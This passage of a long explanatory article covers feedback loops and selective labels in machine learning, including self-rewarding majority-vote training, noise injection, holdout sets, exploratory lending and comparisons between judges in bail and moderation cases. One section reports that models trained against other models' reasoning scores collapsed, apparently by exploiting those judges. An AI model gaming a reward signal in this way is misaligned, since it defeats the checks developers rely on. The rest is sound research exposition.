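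*Abstaining* uses only the model's own answers. In Yan and colleagues' method, the leading answer earns a positive reward only if at least 37.5% of the solutions give it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. The method also penalizes answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks with this method, compared with 41.6% with ordinary majority voting. Most of the gain came from one benchmark on which ordinary voting had broken down. Abstaining protects against weak majorities, but in the worked example the wrong answer, 12, has 62.5% of the votes and leads by 37.5 points, so it would still earn the reward.

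Wang and colleagues' method also relies only on signals from the model itself. For the first update, it chooses the answer to reinforce by counting votes. After that, it adds up how much more likely the latest update made the solutions behind each answer, and chooses the answer with the highest total. It makes more cautious updates when the most common answer has a smaller share of the solutions. The method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but on the 30 competition problems, training still collapsed for two of the five models.

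Ye and colleagues' remedy is to mask the answer tokens. The reward still depends on the vote, but training adjusts only the reasoning, not the tokens of the final answer. This removes the shortcut of making a popular answer more likely regardless of the question. With masking, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved from 53.0% to 63.7% on the validation problems instead of collapsing, and Qwen3-14B-Base ended at 80.3%. Partial masking worked when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual adjustment, but training deteriorated at half and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

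Masking brings in no outside information either. It stops the model from giving answers that don't depend on its reasoning, but if the reasoning rests on a common misconception, the vote will reward it. Still, Ye and colleagues report that during training the model solved, at least once, about 65% of the 3,795 problems it had failed in all eight initial attempts. That figure includes lucky successes over many attempts, but the average success rate on these problems also rose considerably.

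Tool checks do add evidence from outside the model. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets extra votes. In the worked example, suppose the two solutions that end in 15 pass the check, the others fail, and each passing solution counts as five votes. Then 15 wins by ten votes to five, and training reinforces the correct answer.

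With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on another set of 30 competition problems, compared with 15.8% for ordinary voting. On an easier benchmark the gain was only 1.6 points. Python will catch a mistake in arithmetic, but the program is written by a language model that was given the solution. If the solution is based on a misreading of the question, the program may repeat the misreading and confirm the wrong answer.

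An outside source also has to remain reliable while the model trains against it. Ye and colleagues replaced the vote with scores from three separate models built to judge reasoning. Training collapsed within 30 to 40 updates in every case, and accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2%. Human labels, the *m* in Taori and Hashimoto's bound, are harder for a model to exploit in this way if people produce them without seeing its answers. But they too correct only the errors that people do not share with the model.

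### When a majority is worth learning from

Training a model on its own majority answer makes sense when that answer is usually right, the remaining mistakes have little in common, and the training problems are varied rather than a few repeated many times. The labels should also come from the current model. Wilson and colleagues found that the original, untrained model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced much less improvement.

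Developers cannot tell from the votes alone whether the first two conditions hold. A 90% majority may reflect a well-known fact or a common mistake, and rewording the question tests only whether the consensus depends on the wording. Developers need a sample of problems with independently established answers. Suppose they have 200 such problems and the majority is right on 150. Training on the majority answers is likely to help if the 50 mistakes are unrelated. But if 40 of them come from the same misreading of a rule, training will probably teach the model to apply that misreading more consistently, even though the majority is 75% accurate in both cases. The sample also has to resemble the training problems, because majorities are wrong more often on harder problems, as Liao and colleagues found across three benchmarks.

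## Testing whether labels follow the model

An institution can find out whether its labels depend on its model even if it cannot establish the right answers. Labels depend on the model if a case would have received a different label had the model scored it differently. A strong correlation between scores and labels does not establish this, because it can arise when reviewers copy the model's scores or when they never look at the scores but happen to judge cases the same way. To distinguish these possibilities, developers need scores that vary for reasons unrelated to the cases.

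### Estimating feedback from successive scores

Retraining produces some of this variation without any experiment. Hardt shows how to estimate the feedback strength, *b*, from three successive models. In the earlier example of an agency whose reviewers partly follow the model, the scores for one type of applicant were 0.60, 0.52 and 0.472, so they changed by −0.08 and then by −0.048. Each round multiplies the previous change by *b*, so *b* is 0.048/0.08, or 0.6.

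The first score contributed 0.6 × 0.60, or 0.36, to the labels behind the second score of 0.52. Subtracting that from 0.52 leaves 0.16, the part of the label that does not depend on the model. Dividing 0.16 by 1 − *b* gives 0.40, the value at which the scores will settle, so the agency could stop after two rounds of retraining and use 0.40 directly.

The method also works when scores grow without limit. The better video in the earlier table had scores of 2, 5 and 9.5 without a penalty. The changes were 3 and 4.5, so *b* is 1.5 and the model-independent part is 2. If developers use a regularization penalty of δ, they multiply both results by 1 + δ. If feedback differs between types of case, they can repeat the calculation for each type.

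However, the method works only while the model's score is still changing. Once the score has settled at 0.40, both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined. The agency's records would then look the same whether reviewers ignored the score, gave it some weight or approved it every time. Estimates become unreliable well before the score settles. After ten more rounds, it would be changing by about 0.0003 a round, far less than the sampling error of about 0.005 in an average of 10,000 yes-or-no labels.

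The method also fails if reviewers' unaided labels for a given type of case differ between rounds, because policy changes or the institution deals with different people. Suppose reviewers ignore the model, but two revisions of the agency's guidance lower their average rating from 0.60 to 0.52 and then to 0.472. The scores are the same as before, and the formula again gives a *b* of 0.6, although the true value is zero.

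A change in policy can also hide feedback. Suppose *b* really is 0.6, but after the second model stricter guidance raises the reviewers' unaided rating from 0.40 to 0.52. The third score is then 0.4 × 0.52 + 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.52, the same as the second, so the formula gives a *b* of zero. A fourth model offers a partial check, because the ratio of changes should stay the same if nothing else has changed, but a steady trend in policy could also keep that ratio the same.

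### Adding noise to the scores

Developers can avoid both problems by deliberately changing some scores. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues proposed this for a search engine in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013). In their example, a classifier learns that "newsy" results attract more clicks. If the search engine features results the classifier rates as newsy, they get more clicks, and the classifier then rates them as even newsier.

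Turning the classifier off for a while would be a more direct test, but in a large system many classifiers feed into one another. Engineers may not know every route by which a prediction affects later data, or what the rest of the system would do without it. Noise injection requires neither kind of knowledge:

1. The model calculates its prediction for each case.
2. Software adds a small random number to the prediction and records it.
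3. The system uses the altered prediction in place of the original.
4. In the next period, analysts regress the new predictions on the recorded random numbers. The slope is the strength of the feedback.

The random numbers are unrelated to the cases, trends or anything else in the system, so they can be related to later predictions only if the altered predictions changed something. In the paper, the model stays fixed and feedback reaches it through the data it uses, such as click rates. An institution worried about its labels can run the same regression on the labels that the altered cases receive, and the slope is then Hardt's *b*.

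Suppose the agency's score has settled at 0.40, so that Hardt's method no longer works. Software now raises the score to 0.45 for a random half of cases and lowers it to 0.35 for the rest:

| What reviewers do | Average label before the test | Average label, score raised | Average label, score lowered | Estimated *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Give it a weight of 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
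| Approve every score | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1 |

A change in policy during the test would affect both halves equally and leave the difference between them alone.

Small noise, however, gives an imprecise estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the labels, divided by the standard deviation of the noise and by the square root of the number of cases. For yes-or-no labels that average 0.40, the standard deviation is about 0.49. With noise of ±0.05 and 10,000 cases, the standard error is about 0.1, small enough to distinguish a *b* of 0.6 from zero but not from 0.5. To halve the standard error, the agency must double the noise or quadruple the number of cases.

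Wager and colleagues prove that analysts need fewer cases if they first subtract the value they would expect given the original prediction. If that prediction explains three-quarters of the natural variation, they need only a quarter as many. The paper also covers nonlinear feedback, such as a jump at a cutoff, by fitting a flexible curve. But this method cannot detect an effect that is the same for every case, such as reviewers becoming equally harsher toward everyone merely because a model is in use.

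The published tests of the method relied on simulated feedback. The main test used about 100,000 records from a search engine's classifier. Wager and colleagues wrote half a dozen rules that raised certain features after a positive prediction, then applied them to historical data over five simulated periods. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump whose location the researchers had specified in advance. It also worked in six simpler simulations, including one with no feedback.

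*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes how such a loop might start by accident. One team builds a classifier that predicts whether a search has commercial intent, partly from the expected cost of an ad click. An advertising team then uses the classifier to decide how many ads should compete for each search. More competition raises the click cost, which in turn raises the classifier's estimate of commercial intent. The first team can detect this by altering its predictions and giving other teams only the altered versions, without telling them about the change.

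They also simulated a year of weekly predictions in which the team used the noise to estimate the feedback and subtract it. When the noise was a tenth as large as the random variation in the outcome, the early predictions were about as inaccurate as with no correction, but they improved quickly. Noise 0.7 times as large as that variation worked best. At 1.3 times, the early predictions were poor, and the later ones were not accurate enough to make up for them.

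When altered scores are used in decisions about people, an applicant just above a cutoff may be refused because the test randomly lowered their score. Reviewers who learn of the test may also trust the scores less than usual, which would change the effect the agency is trying to measure.

### Detecting changes in who turns up

Predictions can also influence which cases a model receives. A bank that approves a certain kind of loan may attract more applications for it, and fraudsters may abandon a method that a bank has learned to block. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this *performative drift*, as opposed to the *intrinsic drift* that would happen without the model.

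One detector replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. It divides cases into groups by the value of one feature, such as income, and gives every case in a group the same answer. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the answers, so a group that got "yes" now gets "no". Plotted against time, the answers form a checkerboard. The detector then tests whether a class of cases grows or shrinks differently when it receives the right answer than when it receives the wrong one. Because the swaps happen at fixed intervals, a trend with another cause should not keep changing direction with them.

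The researchers tested the detector on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, 50 times for each setting. It detected strong feedback reliably and weak feedback less often, and longer periods between swaps improved detection. In one set of runs where predictions drove similar cases away, it detected feedback in 50% of runs at a low strength and 100% at ten times that strength. It also raised an alarm in 10% of runs with no feedback. Across all the experiments, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 20%. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this low, but they had set the statistical test at a 1% threshold, so the threshold can understate an institution's real risk of a false alarm.

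Two conventional drift detectors show why a special test is useful. One tracked changes in the data and detected most of the feedback when paired with a model that caused it, but it could not distinguish feedback from other changes. The other tracked increases in the model's error rate and detected none of the feedback, because a feedback loop can leave the error rate unchanged or lower it.

The checkerboard lost power when a model that caused feedback handled as little as a quarter of the cases, because that model soon brought the stream to a stable state. In tests on three real datasets with artificial feedback added, detection was nearly perfect on loan and water-quality records at all but the weakest setting, but failed completely on credit card records, of which only 0.17% were fraudulent. The method also cannot detect reviewers who copy the model's answers if the same cases keep arriving.

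The method's greatest drawback is that it deliberately gives some cases the wrong answer. That might be acceptable on a video platform but would not be in a hospital. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that another method is needed where deliberate errors are unethical.

### Keeping some cases free of the model

A *holdout set* is less drastic. The institution picks some cases at random and handles them as if the model did not exist. In a hospital, nobody calculates a risk score for these patients, and doctors treat them according to normal good practice. Training the next model on these patients avoids the bias from naive updating, in which successful treatment makes dangerous conditions look safe. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because the score influenced which patients went untreated.

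Comparing the holdout set with other cases also shows how much the model's scores are shifting the labels. Suppose the agency's reviewers judge a random tenth of applicants without seeing a score. While the model's score is 0.60, they rate these applicants at 0.40 and the others at 0.52, so the score is raising labels by 0.12. Once the score settles at 0.40, both groups average 0.40, even though reviewers still give the score a weight of 0.6. The holdout comparison therefore measures the score's current effect on labels, while noise injection measures how much labels would move if the score changed. If reviewers approve every score, the model stays at 0.60 and the gap between the groups never closes.

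A larger holdout set makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, express the total cost as

*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

where *N* is the number of people, *n* is the number in the holdout set, *k*₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on *n* cases. Adding one more person to the holdout set costs that person *k*₁ − *k*₂(*n*). In return, everyone outside the set gets a slightly better score. The best size is the point at which the two effects balance.

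The researchers applied the formula to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. A score helps doctors decide who should take it. In a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, *N* is 400,000. One estimation method put the best holdout size at 10,271 women and another at 13,313, both about 3% of the total. The choice between them made little difference to the expected number of cases over five years, which was 8,172 with the first and 8,164 with the second. The researchers had no access to the original patient data, so they estimated the benefit of extra training cases from synthetic data.

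On the paper's averages, the about 10,000 women in the holdout set, who get no score, would have very roughly 15 to 30 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if they had one, while the score would prevent several hundred cases among the other women. Both figures depend on a small difference between two uncertain rates, so they show only the rough scale of the harm and the benefit.

Holdout sets are easier to justify in larger populations. If a model's squared error falls in proportion to the number of training cases, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a population 100 times larger needs a holdout set only ten times larger. Under their assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm from imperfect scores grows at least in proportion to the population if a hospital never updates its model or updates it naively. With holdout sets and suitably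 frequent updates, the harm grows only about 100-fold when the population grows 1,000-fold. They argue that refusing to use a holdout set can be the less ethical choice, since everyone then receives a worse score.

The calculation assumes that the model has no effect on people in the holdout set. That assumption fails if doctors learn which symptoms raise the risk score and then judge patients without scores the same way. A hospital can limit this by assigning separate groups of doctors to patients with scores and patients without them.

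### Approving some likely refusals at random

Withholding the score does not help a lender whose staff would reject the same applicants anyway. The lender has to approve some of them, as Monedo did with its randomly approved loans. Machine learning researchers call this *exploration*.

Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, studies when exploration is profitable in the simplest case, where all applicants look identical and share one unknown chance of repaying. A repaid loan earns 1 − *c* and a default loses *c*, so lending is profitable if the chance of repayment is above *c*. For example, suppose *c* is 0.8 and the lender thinks a new group is equally likely to repay 60% or 90% of the time. The average is 75%, so each loan has an expected loss of 0.05. A trial of 100 loans would lose 5 on average, but it would almost certainly reveal which rate is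 correct. There is a 50% chance that the rate is 90%, in which case each later loan earns 0.10 on average, so the trial pays for itself if the lender expects more than 100 later applicants from the group.

Wei's results depend on how much the lender values the future. A lender that cares only about its long-run average profit should always keep some chance of approving every kind of applicant, however bad the record so far. A lender that values future profits less than present ones should instead approve everyone while its estimate of the repayment rate stays above a threshold, then stop for good. The threshold starts below *c* and rises as evidence accumulates, so the lender is more lenient with early applicants than with later ones.

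A permanent refusal to lend can therefore be the most profitable policy even if it is based on a few unlucky early defaults. The lender has no financial reason to check whether those defaults were typical, so a regulator or the lender's own rules would have to require more test loans.

Lenders also need to limit their losses in any one year. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, designed a method that caps the share of approved applicants who default. The lender uses its model to decide on applicants whose type it knows well. It then approves a limited number of the others at random, giving better odds to those who look promising or belong to groups with little data. It keeps that number low enough that the overall share of defaults stays under the cap even if every one of these loans fails.

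Suppose a lender caps its default rate at 15%, and its model approves 1,000 familiar applicants, 7.5% of whom default. The lender can add 88 exploratory loans and stay within the cap even if all 88 default, because it would then have 163 bad loans out of 1,088, or just under 15%.

The researchers simulated 40 rounds of lending with census records of about 251,000 Californians, counting an income above $50,000 as repayment. Each good loan earned $200 and each bad one lost $500. Depending on the fairness rules in use, the method earned an average of $71,500 to $74,700 a round, with standard errors of about $12,000. A model that did not explore earned $71,100, and an ideal model trained on complete data earned $75,700. On a smaller set of German credit records, the method earned $6,400 to $9,400 and the model that did not explore earned $8,700. The differences were well within the margin of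 error on both datasets.

These results suggest that a cap can keep exploration affordable, since two earlier exploration methods without one lost money on the Californian data. They do not show that exploration raises profit, because the model that did not explore was already close to the ideal and had little left to gain. The simulation also revealed each outcome at once, whereas a real lender may wait years and keep using a faulty model in the meantime.

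### When randomizing is unacceptable

A random decision can seriously harm the person who receives it. A court cannot release a defendant it believes to be dangerous just to improve its data, and a platform cannot leave up a credible threat to see what happens. Even a loan approved at random can do harm, since two-thirds of Monedo's random borrowers fell seriously behind. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that a hospital must use a less accurate model if every patient has to receive a score. They consider holdout sets easier to defend when the condition is mild and ordinary care already catches most cases, as with tooth decay.

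An institution can compromise by randomizing decisions only near the cutoff, where it has little reason to prefer either decision. This limits the harm but also limits what the institution can learn. In the earlier lending example, the model gave self-employed applicants a 60% chance of repaying, and the cutoff was 80%. A lender that randomized decisions only for applicants scored between 75% and 80% would never discover that 90% of the self-employed applicants repay.

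If the label is a judgement, the institution can often run a randomized test without changing how it treats anyone. It decides every case as usual, then asks a second reviewer to judge a random sample without seeing the model's score or the first decision. This takes only the second reviewer's time, and a visa office, school or moderation team could do it every month. It does not work for outcomes such as repayment or survival, which a second reviewer cannot determine.

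The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to address feedback loops, but it does not prescribe any of these tests. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Developers must design them to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. According to *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules for high-risk systems, this duty is harder to avoid because a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, even if it only does preparatory work for a human decision.

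The phrase "continue to learn" clearly covers a model that updates itself in use. Whether it covers a model that staff refit once a year and release as a new version is less clear, although the feedback can be just as strong. The original text applied the duty to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as credit scoring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers therefore need to check which timetable is in force.

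### An uninfluenced judgement can still be wrong

All these methods measure the model's influence. If the label is an observed outcome, removing that influence can bring the institution close to the ground truth. For example, a lender that approves applicants at random learns how many of them repay.

If the label is a judgement, the same methods recover only what people would have decided without the model. Suppose the agency adds noise to its scores and finds that *b* is 0.6. Reviewers then rate the applicants in a holdout set at 0.40. Both results are correct, but the true risk is 0.30. The agency would have obtained the same figures if the true risk had been 0.40. Even if it found that the model had no influence, the labels could still be wrong, because reviewers can misread a rule on their own.

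## What differences between decision-makers reveal

Adding noise to scores and keeping a holdout set both require an institution to change how it works. Its existing records can sometimes provide similar evidence if it assigned cases to officials more or less at random, as many courts do among judges working in the same courthouse at the same time. Lenient and strict judges then see similar defendants, but the lenient ones release more of them. The behavior of those extra defendants after release gives some idea of what a strict judge's detainees might have done. Such differences between judges are common in US courts. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes different judges treating the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge's treatment varying from day to day.

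### Testing a model on a lenient judge's cases

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a method called *contraction*, which compares a model with human judges without guessing what detained defendants would have done. Suppose judges A and B each receive 1,000 comparable defendants. A releases 900, of whom 180 miss a court date or commit a crime. B releases 700, of whom 105 do. The comparison with B has four steps:

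1. Developers train a model on other cases.
2. They use it to rank A's 900 released defendants by risk. The outcomes of all 900 are on file.
3. They treat the 200 riskiest as if A had detained them too, which leaves 700, the number that B released.
4. They count the failures among those 700.

If 110 of the 200 had failed, the model's choices leave 70 failures, a third fewer than B's 105 at the same release rate.

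This works even when judges act on information that is not in the file, provided that their caseloads are comparable, they differ in leniency, and they affect defendants' conduct only through the decision to release them. If Judge A also ordered closer supervision, that could explain some of the difference.

The result also reflects A's decisions as well as the model's, because A chose the first 100 people to detain. A may have detained someone because of a threat made in the courtroom that was not recorded in the file, and a model working alone might have released that defendant. Contraction cannot test a policy of releasing more than 90% of defendants, since no judge in the example did so.

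Kleinberg and colleagues applied the method to New York City bail cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that a model could reduce pretrial failures by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without more failures. These citywide estimates also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar files. Mullainathan, who worked on the study, says it found that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

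### Bounds on unseen outcomes

When some outcomes are missing, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the overall rate. Suppose a loan officer approves 70% of applicants, and 10% of those default. Defaulters among approved borrowers make up 7% of all applicants. If all applicants had been approved, the default rate would be 7% if none of the other 30% defaulted and 37% if all of them did.

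Assumptions about the rejected applicants narrow this range. If they are at least as risky as approved borrowers but no more than three times as risky, between 10% and 30% of them would default, and the overall default rate is between 10% and 16%. But if 40% of them would actually default, the overall rate is 19%, which is outside this narrower range, and no one could detect the mistake from the officer's records.

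Other officers with comparable applicants can narrow the range without any assumption about rejected applicants:

| Officer | Approves | Approved borrowers who default | Possible default rate for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 10% | 7.0–37.0% |
| Second | 90% | 12% | 10.8–20.8% |
| Third | 85% | 14% | 11.9–26.9% |
| All three together | | | 11.9–20.8% |

The true rate must lie in every officer's range, so the combined range runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit. If the ranges did not overlap, either the caseloads were not comparable or the officers affected repayment in some other way.

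The third officer approves fewer people than the second but sees more defaults, so the third must have approved some people whom the second would have rejected. This violates *monotonicity*, the assumption that a more lenient official would approve everyone a stricter one approves. Many earlier studies based on random assignment relied on it. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) gives an example in which one judge finds 95% of negligent people and 5% of careful people liable, while another finds 55% of negligent people and 45% of careful people liable. Among 600 negligent and 400 careful people, the first judge would find 590 liable and the second 510. The first would find 240 more negligent people and 160 fewer careful people liable, but a study that assumed monotonicity would treat the difference as 80 extra people found liable.

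### Random assignment as an instrument

Economists call the assignment of an official an *instrumental variable*, something that changes a decision but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use this framework to study when differences between officials give an exact answer instead of a range. They describe contraction as a heuristic and show that random assignment alone is not enough for an exact answer.

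For two judges, the exact formula divides the difference in failures by the difference in releases. In the bail example, A had 75 more failures than B and released 200 more people, so the formula gives a failure rate of 37.5% for all defendants. This is impossible, because 180 of A's 1,000 defendants failed and only 100 have unseen outcomes, which puts the rate between 18% and 28%.

The formula goes wrong because it requires the gap between the judges' release rates to be unrelated to any risk missing from the file. If the judges differ mainly over risky defendants, the extra 200 are not typical of the whole caseload. The condition holds if the file contains everything that helps predict the outcome, or if every judge responds to the hidden information in the same additive way. Chen, Li and Mao consider this condition too strong for many real settings. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic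 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives only ranges for cases where the official saw more than the record contains.

Worst-case training works with ranges that lenders assume, and it also works with ranges derived from comparing officials. Chen, Li and Mao tested this second method on 10,459 loans with known outcomes. They divided the loans among ten simulated loan officers, then hid the outcomes of "rejected" applicants. The method's advantage over training on approved borrowers alone grew as hidden information had more influence on approval. It also did better than the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

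### Bail decisions in New York

Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, used about 595,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to calculate ranges for the share of defendants who would miss a hearing or be arrested again if judges released everyone. Judges released 69.7% of Black defendants, and 22.9% of all Black defendants were released and then missed a hearing or were arrested again. Without a comparison between judges, the range for Black defendants was 22.9–53.2%. Combining the judges' separate ranges narrowed it to 32.3–43.5%. For white defendants, the combined range was 28.1–39.2%. These estimates do not require monotonicity, but they assume that releasing everyone would not itself change how defendants behave.

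The ranges also show that the judges' mistakes differed by defendants' race. In one of the paper's estimates, the failure rate if everyone were released would be 40.0% for Black defendants and 33.5% for white defendants. At those rates, judges released about 78% of the Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble, compared with 84% of the white defendants who would have done so. Across the range of possible failure rates, the average gap in release rates between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct was 4.0 to 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 1.0 to 9.6). Comparing judges can therefore reveal an institutional error in their average decisions if there are records of outcomes for the people they release, although new arrests are an imperfect measure of misconduct.

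A more modest policy turned out to be harder to evaluate. Suppose the strictest 90% of judges had to match the release rate of the most lenient 10%. They might choose to release people whom no judge had released before, and the records would then contain no evidence about them. Kolesár and colleagues show how assumptions narrow the range for the additional Black defendants released:

| Assumptions beyond random assignment | Failure rate among the extra releases |
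|---|---|
| The quota makes no judge detain someone they would have released | 0–100% |
| Also, judges release safer people first | 32.3–66.5% |
| Instead, strict judges would detain at most 2.5% of the people lenient judges release | 44.9–58.0% |
| Both | 46.7–56.3% |

The 2.5% limit came from a statistical model fitted to rulings by appeal judges in São Paulo who decided the same cases. If New York bail judges working alone disagree more than that, the true rate could lie outside the last two ranges. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, with a confidence interval of 26.3–76.7% when the limit is in place.

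### When no outcome exists

Content moderation has no later event, like a missed hearing, to check decisions against, but random assignment can still show that some decisions were wrong. Suppose two reviewers have comparable caseloads, and one removes 20% of posts while the other removes 30%. If both judged the same posts, they would disagree on at least 10%. If each post either breaks the rules or doesn't, one reviewer is wrong in every disagreement, so their error rates add up to at least 10%, an average of at least 5%. With 1,000 posts each, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points.

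The removal rates do not show which reviewer is wrong. The second may remove too much, the first may remove too little, or both may make mistakes. If only 10% of posts break the rules, the reviewers' error rates are at least 10% and 20%, an average of 15%.

Similar removal rates don't show that reviewers agree, either. Two reviewers could each remove 25% of posts without choosing any of the same ones. They would then disagree on half of all posts, and their average error rate would be at least 25%. Less disagreement is possible when both decision-makers give the same answer in nearly every case. Kolesár and colleagues point out that two judges who each release 99% of defendants can disagree on no more than 2% of cases, while two who each release 50% could disagree on every case. To measure disagreement directly, an institution must give both officials some of the same cases. This comparison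 still can't reveal mistakes that both officials make, such as removing the Colombian police cartoon.

When officials disagree on the same case, developers need an assumption to turn their votes into a label. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) compares several methods for human rights cases decided by a Chamber of seven judges. If four judges find a violation and three do not, averaging gives a label of 0.57. A rule that trusts any vote for a violation gives 1, and a rule that trusts any vote against gives 0. Another method uses only cases that a larger Grand Chamber decided. This avoids the split vote but assumes that those cases are typical, even though the first decision may influence which cases are appealed.

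### Treating expert consistency as evidence

The methods based on outcomes learn from cases where officials differ, whereas De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, proposed learning from cases where officials agree. Horvitz–Thompson weighting can correct patrol records, but it does not help if an agency never investigates a certain type of call, because there are no outcomes to weight.

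Their method trains one model to predict the officials' decisions. If that model gives a case less than a 5% chance of investigation, developers treat the decision not to investigate as the correct label and add it to the training data for the risk model. This assumes that when experts almost always dismiss a certain type of case, they are usually right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on child-welfare hotline calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, involving 47,305 children. The agency knew whether a child later entered foster care only if a worker had sent the call for investigation. Adding the workers' confident dismissals did not change the model's overall performance on the real data, because there were few such dismissals. It made a large difference on partly artificial data, but the researchers had constructed those data so that the confident dismissals were correct.

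*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a 2021 follow-up by De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, checks whether apparent consistency comes from many experts or only a few, which is useful when only one expert has judged each case. In a simulation of emergency-room triage with 20 experts, a model trained only on hospital admissions had an AUC of 0.80 for identifying patients who needed priority. Adding consistent expert decisions raised the AUC to 0.86, even when every expert wrongly dismissed between 70% and 100% of one type of patient. The model did not reproduce that error because the experts as a group did not make it consistently enough.

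This protection disappears once a mistake becomes nearly universal. With a 5% threshold, the method can ignore a prejudice that leads officials to refuse a group 80% of the time but may learn one that raises the refusal rate to 98%. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that shared expertise and shared error look the same in records of decisions. They suggest checking whether the method changes how often the model flags different groups, but a change could also mean that the model has become more accurate.

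Uniform decisions may also reflect a rule instead of anyone's judgement. The 2018 paper gives the example of defendants who are legally ineligible for bail. Every judge detains them because the law requires it, so the judges' agreement doesn't show that each defendant would have committed another crime. The method could likewise label everyone below LendingClub's credit-score cutoff as a defaulter.

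The repayment records of the few approved applicants are worth checking before developers assign outcomes to the rejected ones. Suppose officers approve only 30 of 1,000 similar applicants, and 27 of the 30 repay. The method would label the other 970 as defaulters, so the training data would show a 2.7% repayment rate for the group, even though 90% of those approved repaid. The 30 may have been unusually good applicants, but the gap is large enough to justify approving more of the group in a trial.

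### Pseudo-labels for untested patients

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, address a related problem in medicine, where records often count patients without a test result as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, a model trained on those records will underestimate that group's risk. Their method works as follows:

1. Developers train a risk model on tested patients, and a second model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested.
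2. They give untested patients the risk model's predicted probability as a temporary label, so a patient might count as 30% ill.
3. They retrain the risk model on the test results and temporary labels. An extra term lowers its predictions for untested patients, especially those of a type that doctors often test.
4. They update the temporary labels and repeat until the predictions settle.

Patients whom doctors seldom test keep more of their predicted risk, so they move up the ranking. In one simulation where doctors tested a quarter of patients, counting the untested as healthy gave a median AUC of 0.657, while the new method scored 0.787. Training only on tested patients scored slightly higher, at 0.815, but its results varied more between simulations and its largest performance gap between groups was wider (0.083 versus 0.060). On records of 5,301 hospital patients with simulated testing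 decisions, the new method scored 0.620 for predicting sepsis, close to the 0.633 from training on complete labels.

Chang and Wiens assume that the recorded details and group membership explain who gets tested. Their method does not allow for a doctor who notices something that is not in the record, as methods based on random assignment can. It also cannot learn about patients who have no chance of being tested. For them, it keeps the risk model's guess, while De-Arteaga's method would accept the doctors' decision not to test. Neither method can check its answer for these patients, because they have no test results.

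### When every official sees the same model

All these methods can lose information, or become misleading, once officials start following the same model. Suppose the three loan officers now approve the same 80% of applicants, and 10% of those default. Each officer's records then put the default rate for all applicants between 8% and 28%, a range more than twice as wide as the 11.9–20.8% their combined records gave when they made different decisions. Contraction can no longer use an unusually lenient official's cases, so it can test only models that approve fewer than 80% of applicants.

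The exact formula becomes unstable when approval rates are close, because it divides by the difference between them. If judges' release rates differ by 20 percentage points, an error of half a point in the measured difference in failures changes the answer by 2.5 points. If the release rates differ by one point, the same error changes the answer by 50 points.

In content moderation, the two reviewers might both start removing 25% of posts. The minimum average error implied by their removal rates would then fall from 5% to zero, even if they agreed only because they now made the same mistake.

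The expert-consistency method is at greater risk, because it would treat the new agreement as evidence. If officers used to refuse 70% of a certain type of applicant, the method would have left the refused applicants' outcomes blank. If officers now follow a model and refuse 98%, the method labels the refused applicants as defaulters and trains the next model on those labels. Its check that many experts support a prediction would pass, even though all of them were following one model. Chang and Wiens's method also has trouble if doctors adopt a strict cutoff for testing, since patients below it then have almost no chance of being tested.

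Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that deploying a prediction tool amounts to a policy change in how officials make decisions. Records from before deployment can therefore show how officials differed then, but not whether they still do. Some differences may remain if officials can override the model and vary in how they do so.

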